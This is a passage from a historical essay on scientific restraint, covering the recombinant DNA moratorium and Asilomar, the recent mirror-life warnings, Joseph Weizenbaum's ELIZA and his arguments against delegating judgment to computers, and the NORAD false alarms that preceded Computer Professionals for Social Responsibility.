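Reproduction also makes an accident different from a chemical spill, because the amount released can grow. The usual laboratory bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, can divide about every twenty minutes in good conditions, so one cell could have a billion descendants in ten hours. Most escaped bacteria would find poor conditions and die, but the size of the leak is still an unreliable guide to the eventual damage. Bacteria also pass plasmids to one another, so the new DNA could outlast the strain that escaped with it. Other strains of *E. coli* live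 in the human gut and could receive these plasmids.

### The call for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the work at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. He feared that the virus's genes would end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the dispute that followed.

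Pollack had some reason to worry. Batches of polio vaccine had already carried SV40 into many people by accident, and nobody knew what it would do to them. Many of the new molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and still sucked virus cultures into glass tubes, with a cotton plug to protect their mouths. Berg dismissed the objection at first, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, and within months he gave up the idea of putting the virus into bacteria.

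That summer Berg presented his plans at a school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued over them until midnight. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, cites an account in which the young Europeans wanted to talk about engineering human beings, while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Over the next four years the scientists in charge mostly limited the discussion to health hazards, and their critics continued to hold this against them.

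By June 1973, joining DNA from different species had become fairly easy. That month, a majority of the biologists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that the method might eventually create viruses with unpredictable activity, and that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a committee to study the matter but did not ask anyone to stop work.

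The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) urged scientists throughout the world to join the committee in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee asked biologists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory body and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

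Berg's committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile experiments. Two of the letter's eleven signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had done much to develop the method and had a lot to lose by stopping.

The moratorium had no penalties, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it, despite protests from many scientists. Wiener's refusal in 1947 had only withheld his own paper from people who could find it elsewhere. The biologists achieved much more, probably because few laboratories had yet mastered the method and the halt was narrow and short. Scientists could continue most recombinant work, and they knew that a meeting would review the matter within months.

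### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 people gathered on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were scientists from the United States, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives and, according to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), sixteen journalists attended. On 27 February, the scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Lawyers at the meeting had helped to focus the scientists' attention. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the researchers to take the lead in being careful or others would step in.

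The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the agreement. Its main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because those estimates were largely guesses, precautions were to start high and come down as people learned more. The scientists ranked DNA from primates as riskier than DNA from frogs, for example, because primate DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

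The meeting's most original idea was to weaken the bacteria. Biologists could breed strains that survived only in special laboratory conditions, so that any bacteria that got past the walls and filters would die. They had to test that the strains were this weak before relying on them.

NIH turned these principles into guidelines stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, and Fredrickson released them on 23 June 1976. Every permitted experiment had a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, which ran from EK1 to EK3 for the standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*.

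| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Added precautions, such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure below that of the surrounding building, so that air flows in, not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which seldom settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
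| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals |

The guidelines required both kinds of containment because weakening the strain reduced the consequences of a spill and physical barriers made a spill less likely. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so even with an EK2 strain, about a thousand cells would survive a 100-millilitre spill and about 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill. The guidelines set ten litres as the limit for bacteria known to make harmful products.

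The guidelines also forbade biologists to deliberately release any recombinant organism. But they applied only to NIH's own laboratories and those it funded (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for the work they funded. Companies spending their own money could ignore them, although most chose to comply.

### Irreversibility, false alarm and missing subjects

Erwin Chargaff, a retired Columbia University biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA, thought the whole approach was wrong. He asked, as quoted in Time's *Doomsday*, whether anyone had the right "to counteract, irreversibly, the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists' ambition and curiosity. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he wrote that people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the Moon, but cannot recall a new form of life.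 He also found it absurd to use a bacterium that lives inside human beings. He blamed his profession's habits as well, and according to The New York Review of Books, he gave the name devil's doctrine to the belief that whatever can be done must be done.

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared the unpredictable results of breaching what he called an evolutionary barrier, the long-standing inability of most species to breed with one another. *Time* described this worry as partly philosophical and perhaps mystical. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, was so confident of the method's safety that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA. He argued that gut bacteria must have been picking up DNA from dying human cells for millions of years, so many of the combinations that frightened people had probably already arisen in nature and proved feeble.

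Biologists have since found that genes cross between distant species more often than Sinsheimer supposed, which weakens his argument. Chargaff's argument holds up better, although it concerns only how bad a mistake would be, not how likely. It is a good reason to pause the research and run tests in sealed laboratories, but not to abandon the research permanently, unless the tests are too dangerous or cannot answer the question.

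James Watson signed the Berg letter in 1974, but at Asilomar he wanted the moratorium to end. Later in the decade he campaigned against the regulations and said that raising the alarm had been a mistake. Nobody had fallen ill, as he could point out, but the letter had never claimed that anyone would, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small.

Science for the People objected from the left. Its genetic engineering group, which included the biologists Jonathan Beckwith and Jonathan King, asked for public participation in the decisions in a statement to the meeting, *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues. They did not think the people developing a technique should be the only ones to regulate it. In Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, the group questioned the promised benefits, including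 a breakthrough in world food production, and asked how the public could gain control of government science policy.

Members of the group also complained, correctly, that the scientists had kept weapons and ownership off the agenda. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that biological warfare worried many attendees, but excluded it because they expected the discussion to cause alarm. The reason they gave was that the 1972 convention on biological weapons already covered it. Despite the convention, the Soviet Union was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques when it sent three respected scientists to Asilomar. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat, was not there.

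Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. NIH was still collecting opinions on who should own such inventions when it published *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). By then, some of the scientists advising on safety had a financial stake in that decision.

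### Cambridge decides for itself

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first public body to take the decision away from scientists. In 1976 Harvard planned to convert a laboratory there for P3 work, and some of its own biologists objected. The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines, and a second on 7 July. Both drew crowds too big for the chamber, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), which supported the objectors. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were not scientists and did not understand its abbreviations. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the exchange.

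The council asked both universities to hold off on the riskier work for three months, later extended the pause, and appointed a review board of residents not involved in the research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Vellucci still proposed a complete ban. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the ban failed and that the council passed the board's rules by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977, with Vellucci voting for them.

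Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It put a member of the community on each institution's safety committee and required laboratories to try to check whether the bacteria used in experiments were surviving in their workers' intestines. It forbade experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

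Ordinary citizens did not panic or stop the research, though some people had expected them to. The ordinance did no obvious harm to business. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, where companies later knew what rules they would face. That probably gives the ordinance too much credit, since the companies also wanted to be near MIT.

### Bills that failed and rules that shrank

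Elsewhere the argument turned nasty. Richard Goldstein, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, told *Time* that there had been "character assassinations left and right". In March 1977, opponents took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum in Washington, chanting "We shall not be cloned". The Federation of American Scientists (1976) called the ability to transplant genes at least as far-reaching as splitting the atom and promised to watch it just as steadily.

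Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), records that four committees held hearings and that the two main bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee. Neither reached a vote of the full chamber. A 1980 bill got no further, though it would only have required companies and other laboratories outside the guidelines to tell the government what they were doing.

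Scientists helped to defeat the bills. At the 1977 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, four years after participants at the same meeting had raised the alarm, more than a hundred participants signed a letter to Congress warning against the proposed laws. They had better evidence than before, because specialists in infectious disease had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to start an epidemic. In a later NIH experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

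NIH began to relax its rules in December 1978, when it also added six non-biologists to its advisory committee. In July 1981 it exempted nearly all work with K-12, which accounted for about 80 per cent of studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed that year to make the guidelines voluntary and drop the penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. That June, with the Soviet biological weapons programme well under way, it decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop such weapons, again because the 1972 convention already prohibited it.

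### Did the restraint work?

The National Library of Medicine's favourable history describes scientists regulating themselves out of professional duty and concludes that the guidelines prevented problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. It also says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. That is true of the proposals in Congress, but Cambridge did pass legal controls, and Johnson notes that several states and other local governments also regulated the research. Even the federal system was only partly self-regulation, because NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules.

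Critics see Asilomar as a way of keeping other people out of the oversight of science. Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, say it "enshrined the precedent that scientists would oversee their own enterprises". In a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, Berg partly supports this view, recalling that researchers had feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who helped to organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event", which people invoke in all sorts of ways. Cobb says that most molecular biologists of the time took no part in the debate, and that some may not have been interested.

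Fear of legislation was clearly one of the motives, but the scientists' restraint did not keep legislators away. Fredrickson thought they had jeopardised their own freedom by restricting themselves, and the sequence of events supports his view, because the bills and hearings followed their public warning. If Berg's committee had wanted above all to avoid regulation, it would have done better not to publish that warning in *Science*. The guidelines that came out of Asilomar later helped to prevent legislation, because opponents of the bills could argue that a working system already existed.

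No recombinant organism from these laboratories is known to have caused an epidemic, but that does not establish that the rules prevented one. If the experiments were nearly harmless, the record would have been the same under much looser rules. The episode shows that competing scientists can stop for about seven months when the pause is narrow and its end is in sight. It gives much less reason to think that they will stop permanently, or that their agreement will restrain a government that wants a weapon.

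### A warning before the technology exists

Fifty years after the Berg letter, biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Living things use almost entirely one form of each, left-handed for the building blocks of proteins and right-handed for most of the important sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

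In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, arguing that nobody should make a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group estimated that the ability to make a mirror organism was at least a decade away and would need a large investment.

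Immune systems identify many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria also depend on molecular shape. The scientists warned that a mirror bacterium might therefore escape both the body's defences and the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and could infect people, animals and plants. It would have fewer nutrients to live on, which might be enough to stop it, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one could survive outside the laboratory and even thrive.

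Chargaff's argument is much stronger for mirror life than it was for recombinant DNA in 1976. NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because researchers had tested ordinary and weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and found little danger. Nobody can test a complete mirror bacterium without first making one, which is what the scientists want to prevent.

Researchers discussed mirror life at several meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and another in Manchester in September. They agreed more about the organism than about the work that might lead to it. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told *Nature* that year that almost everyone considered making mirror life "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Separate mirror molecules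 cannot reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body is slow to break them down. But chemists working on such drugs may also unintentionally bring a mirror cell closer. Setting limits early will stop some useful research, but waiting may leave the last step too easy.

The proposals of 2026 try to prevent the creation of mirror organisms without restricting work on useful molecules. The *Straits Times* article calls for global rules, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and limits on work aimed at mirror life, but would leave useful molecules alone. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban and others want heavy restrictions. The Russian-language site kz24.news, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, reports at second hand that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone in the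 world from creating mirror life. That strategy would be relinquishment, and it goes further than the 2024 article, which left room for new evidence.

The same site reports that British government science advisers were less sure of the danger, noting that a reversed structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Specialists in synthetic biology, biosafety and regulation met at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026 to discuss what to do. The specialists have more time than Berg's committee had, because several laboratories were already planning their experiments when the committee asked them to wait.

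## Joseph Weizenbaum's case against handing judgment to computers

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 feared an accident. Two years later Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at MIT, argued that some uses of computers would be wrong even if the machines worked perfectly. He came to this view partly because people trusted ELIZA, a small program he had written, far more than he thought they should.

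### How ELIZA worked

A person using ELIZA typed a sentence in ordinary English at a typewriter connected to a large computer, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method step by step because he wanted readers to stop finding the program marvellous.

ELIZA followed a script, which was a list of keywords with rules attached. It looked for the highest-ranking keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence using a pattern attached to that keyword, and built a reply from the pieces. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made ELIZA respond roughly like a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, encouraging patients to talk by turning their statements back to them.

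| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The user types a sentence | Well, my boyfriend made me come here. |
| ELIZA finds no keyword before the comma and drops that part | my boyfriend made me come here |
| It finds the keyword "my" and swaps the pronouns | your boyfriend made you come here |
| It splits the sentence around "your" | (nothing) + your + boyfriend made you come here |
| It puts the last piece into a stock reply, "Your …" | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

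ELIZA did not need any information about what a boyfriend is to choose its replies. It had first tried another pattern for "my", but that pattern required a family word such as "mother", and "boyfriend" was not on the list. The next time the successful pattern matched, the program would use a different stock reply, "Why do you say your …", to avoid repeating itself.

Whenever "my" was the top keyword, ELIZA also generated a second remark and stored it. Later in the same conversation, the user typed only "Bullies", which contained no keyword. ELIZA printed a question about whether that had anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend had made the user come there. A counter triggered this seemingly insightful question. Weizenbaum wrote in his paper only that a "counting mechanism" had to be in a particular state, but Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found the program's original code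 among his papers in 2021. According to Shrager's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021), the counter runs repeatedly from one to four. If it is at four when a sentence has no keyword, the program prints the oldest stored remark.

Most programmers had believed that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in Lisp, because a colleague's Lisp copy had spread over the early computer networks. He had used MAD-SLIP, which combined an older language with his own list-handling tools. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes getting the recovered code to run on a simulation of the original computer on 21 December 2024. This version lacks a few features of the published one, but it has a working mode for teaching it new rules, which Weizenbaum had barely mentioned in print. Given the published script, it reproduced the famous conversation almost exactly. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly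 made up that conversation for the paper or heavily tidied a real one, so the restoration shows that ELIZA could give such apt replies, but not how often users got them.

### The people who confided in it

Weizenbaum had expected ELIZA to fool people. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study how people interpret and misinterpret one another, and points to a 1962 article in which he admired the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" in a simple game-playing program. He had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum already warned that people who credit a machine with understanding may go on to credit it with judgment, and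 added that "a certain danger lurks there".

The strength of people's reactions to ELIZA still surprised Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That conclusion goes further than his secretary's request supports, since people also keep diaries private without thinking that the paper understands them.

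Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, list two other reactions that shocked him. Some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, and some therapists proposed to automate their own work. The best known of these therapists was Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist whom Weizenbaum had thanked in a 1963 paper for generous advice. In 1966, Colby and two colleagues described their own therapy program. They pointed out that mental hospitals were short of therapists and suggested that one computer system might treat several hundred patients an hour, with a human therapist helping to design and run it.

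A programmer recalls on Shrager's page that after *Playboy* wrote about a copy of ELIZA at a California company, other therapists telephoned to offer their expertise. But when two psychology professors came to see the program, they laughed and called it a perfect demonstration of how not to do Rogerian therapy. Weizenbaum asked how psychiatrists must already see their patients if they thought a set of rules could treat them.

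### Deciding, choosing and losing track

Weizenbaum's book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding means working out an answer by rules, which a computer can do. A program could decide, for example, which prisoners have served long enough to qualify for parole. Choosing requires judgment about what matters, such as whether to show mercy to a particular prisoner, and Weizenbaum thought people acquire this judgment by having a body, growing up in a family, and knowing love and loss. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's laboratory for it, had once asked him what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene.

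He also argued that nobody understood many of the large programs already in use. Dozens of people write such a program over several years, patch it when it fails, and then leave. Their successors do not know what rules it uses to reach its results, and they are afraid to change it much in case it stops working. Meanwhile the organisation comes to depend on it. Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine too late to stop it, and Weizenbaum thought this had already happened in ordinary offices.

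ELIZA itself is a small example. Its main program is only about 230 lines long, but it has almost no comments, and Shrager thought it looked like gibberish at first. Lane and colleagues had to rewrite several missing functions and find one wrong character before it would hold a conversation. They discovered only by running it that it crashes when a user includes a number in a sentence.

### Speech recognition and the war

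Weizenbaum held that some computer applications should not be built at all. He called some obscene, meaning that the very idea ought to disgust a civilised person. His examples were connecting an animal's brain to a computer and replacing a person with a machine in a relationship that depends on respect, understanding and love, as he thought therapy did. He also opposed work with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, especially if it met no pressing human need.

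His main example of such side effects was automatic speech recognition, which the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was funding. He wrote that ARPA saw the project as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield". He also expected governments to use it to listen to telephone calls, which still took too much human labour to do on a large scale. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) cited a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency already used computers to sort nearly all cable and telex messages leaving the country. He thought that only the lack of speech recognition had kept the agency from including telephone calls.

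Weizenbaum opposed the Vietnam War and refers to it throughout *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He described scientists who wanted to stop the heavy bombing in Vietnam. According to a University of St Andrews summary of the book, they did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum used the term "instrumental reason" for this habit of comparing ways to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is right. He also recounted that, during the secret bombing of Cambodia, Pentagon computers turned true reports of the raids into false ones for officials to read.

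Weizenbaum included himself and his university in his criticism. ARPA had helped pay for ELIZA, and MIT was still a major defence contractor despite the research stoppage of March 1969. His family had fled Nazi Germany in 1936, and he had little patience with scholars who said their work was neutral. Wiener had believed that the creators of cybernetics could not suppress it, but Weizenbaum called the belief in technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it lets people feel that refusing would be pointless.

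### "An Unreasonable Book"

McCarthy answered with a review called *An Unreasonable Book*, which he circulated in draft over the computer network in the spring of 1976. He found Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. Its suggestion that some research was obscene frightened him, because officials and activists could apply so vague a word to anything they disliked. He thought computer therapy would be perfectly moral if it cured people, though he doubted that anyone yet knew how to do it.

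McCarthy's draft traced the book's rhetoric to the new left, and Weizenbaum replied on 16 April that people had not long ago used the word "commie" for the same purpose. Two days later McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered to drop the sentence if he could not make it clearer. Weizenbaum thought the Defense Department was bad on the whole, and McCarthy explained that he had wanted to defend it because he believed the country was suffering from scientists' estrangement from it.

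McCarthy had read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum pointed to a page where he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer would learn about the world so differently that its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns. McCarthy replied that people who are both deaf and blind also learn very differently, yet come to see the world much as others do. This shows that a mind can learn a great deal from limited sensory input. But deaf-blind people also have human bodies and families, which is where Weizenbaum thought the important knowledge came from.

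Weizenbaum compared cures by a computer therapist to those of lobotomy, which relieved some mental disorders but did terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this would damage the wider culture's idea of what a human being is. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys someone's personality is no cure, and proposed testing a therapy program for benefits and side effects like any other treatment. Such tests would address much of Weizenbaum's objection, since researchers can ask patients how they see themselves. A trial could not measure a slow change in a whole culture, but Weizenbaum offered no evidence that such a change would happen.

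McCarthy was strongest when he asked for a definition of obscenity and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He also asked what Weizenbaum's principle implied for recombinant DNA, where the biologists had worried only about something infectious escaping. Berg's committee had named the experiments it wanted scientists to postpone, whereas Weizenbaum relied on readers' sense of disgust, which varies from person to person. McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to a debate at MIT. That September, in a message to the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy would not "correct" his review and said that his own reply therefore still stood.

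Other researchers accepted more of the book. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, welcomed its challenge to sharpen moral criteria. At MIT's own AI laboratory, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) thought shrill accusations hid the book's good points, which he restated calmly. He agreed that a computer should not be a psychiatrist or a judge, but for the technical reason that both jobs require a great deal of shared culture with the client. He also wrote that a human must answer for anything a machine does, at least until somebody works out what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

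The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who helped develop AI programs for chemistry at Stanford, agreed with Weizenbaum that compassion and judgment need a lifetime of being human. In *Weizenbaum book*, Lederberg (1976) rejected much of the rest of his argument as obscurantism, and recalled that biologists who thought heredity lay beyond chemistry had delayed the discovery of DNA's structure. He accepted that people might have to use programs they did not understand, provided they treated each one as an experiment and trusted it only after experience. That is sensible when a chemist can check a program's analysis, but it helps less with a program that recommends prison sentences, because there is no agreed right answer.

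### What machines cannot do, or what people should not delegate

Weizenbaum argued both that computers lacked something and that people should keep certain tasks for themselves, and he often moved between these claims without saying so. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he wrote that neither people nor machines understand anything absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose. In the 1976 book he wrote that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". That is a good reason for caution, but it no longer applies if computers begin to give sound advice.

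As of 2026, AI systems can discuss almost any subject at length. From an enormous amount of human writing, they have learned far more of what people say about their lives than Weizenbaum expected of a machine, though they have not lived human lives themselves. He wrote in 1976 that he could not see how a computer could cure patients in any reasonable sense of the word. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a randomised trial in which people with depression or anxiety who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial makes the claim that machines cannot help look weak, but it does not show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, because a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

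Weizenbaum's argument about delegation holds up better, at least for decisions that people cannot refuse. A judge has to give reasons for a sentence and answer for it, and making a program more accurate does not make it accountable. The problem of programs that nobody understands has also grown, since engineers train today's systems on examples and cannot simply inspect a system to find out why it gave a particular answer. Weizenbaum's position is harder to defend for therapy, because an adult who chooses to talk to a program can also stop.

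Weizenbaum was half right about speech recognition. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was turning phone calls into searchable text, much as he had feared. But he had expected that only governments and a few very large companies could afford the technology, and it now runs on ordinary phones, where deaf people use it to follow conversations. Lederberg had warned that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but he had also hoped it would free typists from transcribing other people's words.

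### Readers without a policy

The book reached many people outside computing. McCarthy complained that an advertisement for it in *Scientific American* carried praise from a prominent MIT physicist. A reviewer in a home-computing magazine called it "a bellow of anguish", according to Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship*. *The New York Times Book Review* accepted a much less enthusiastic review by Lederberg but, as far as he knew, never published it. The 1978 German translation reached its fifteenth printing in 2020, according to Sarasin (2022).

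Weizenbaum remained blunt in his later criticism. Edward Feigenbaum, who had introduced him to Colby, later co-wrote *The Fifth Generation*, which warned intellectuals that they would be left behind if they did not embrace the computer. In The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum compared the warning to a speech at the Nazi book burning of 1933.

No known law, funding rule or moratorium followed from *Computer Power and Human Reason*. ARPA's speech programme ended in 1976 because the agency decided not to fund a successor. The agency resumed speech research in the 1980s. Weizenbaum gave officials little to act on. He wanted individual scientists to consult their consciences, and he told McCarthy that people do not need experts to guide them on moral questions. Computer scientists organised against particular military systems in the 1980s, but there was no comparable campaign against Colby's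 idea.

In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, but it still lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork. State officials said they wanted to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect therapists' jobs.

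## Computer scientists against automated nuclear defence

Weizenbaum left individual scientists to decide which tasks computers should not be given. In the 1980s some of his colleagues organised against the American government's plan to build computers that would run the defence against Soviet missiles. American officers already relied on computers to detect whether missiles were on the way.

### False alarms and launch on warning

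On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft meant to carry the president during a nuclear war, without him on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack, for testing the computers, had somehow got into the live display, and the press was misled by reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. A later Archive posting puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

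Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. NORAD's computer sent routine messages giving the number of missiles launched, which was normally 000. On 3 June some of the zeros came out as twos, so Strategic Air Command read that 2 missiles, and then 200, were coming from submarines. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD kept the computer running to find the fault, which recurred three days later and set off the same precautions. The Pentagon blamed a chip that cost 46 cents, but engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

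During one of these alarms Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of anyone doing something irretrievable. The incidents partly support Brown, because officers checked the computers' messages against the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood their forces down. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers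 might have reacted more dangerously if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis with Moscow. He also argued that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals when the fault lay partly in how they had designed the system.

The officers could check because nobody had to fire at once. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. It appeals to planners because missiles left in their silos may be destroyed. The National Security Archive (2019) also traces it to American war plans, which called for striking "time urgent" targets such as Soviet missile and air bases as soon as warning arrived. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory, but an attack from submarines near the coast might come with only three to seven minutes' notice.

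Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that planners weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation when they adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. A faulty chip could lead to a mistaken launch if people had too little time to catch the error, even without the learning machine in charge of missiles that Wiener had worried about.

### A mailing list at Xerox

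In 1981 Severo Ornstein and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), in California, started an email list for people worried about nuclear war. Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computer network for air defence. Researchers and students from nearby Stanford University joined. The group settled on the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation early in 1983 (Finn and DuPont, 2020, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*).

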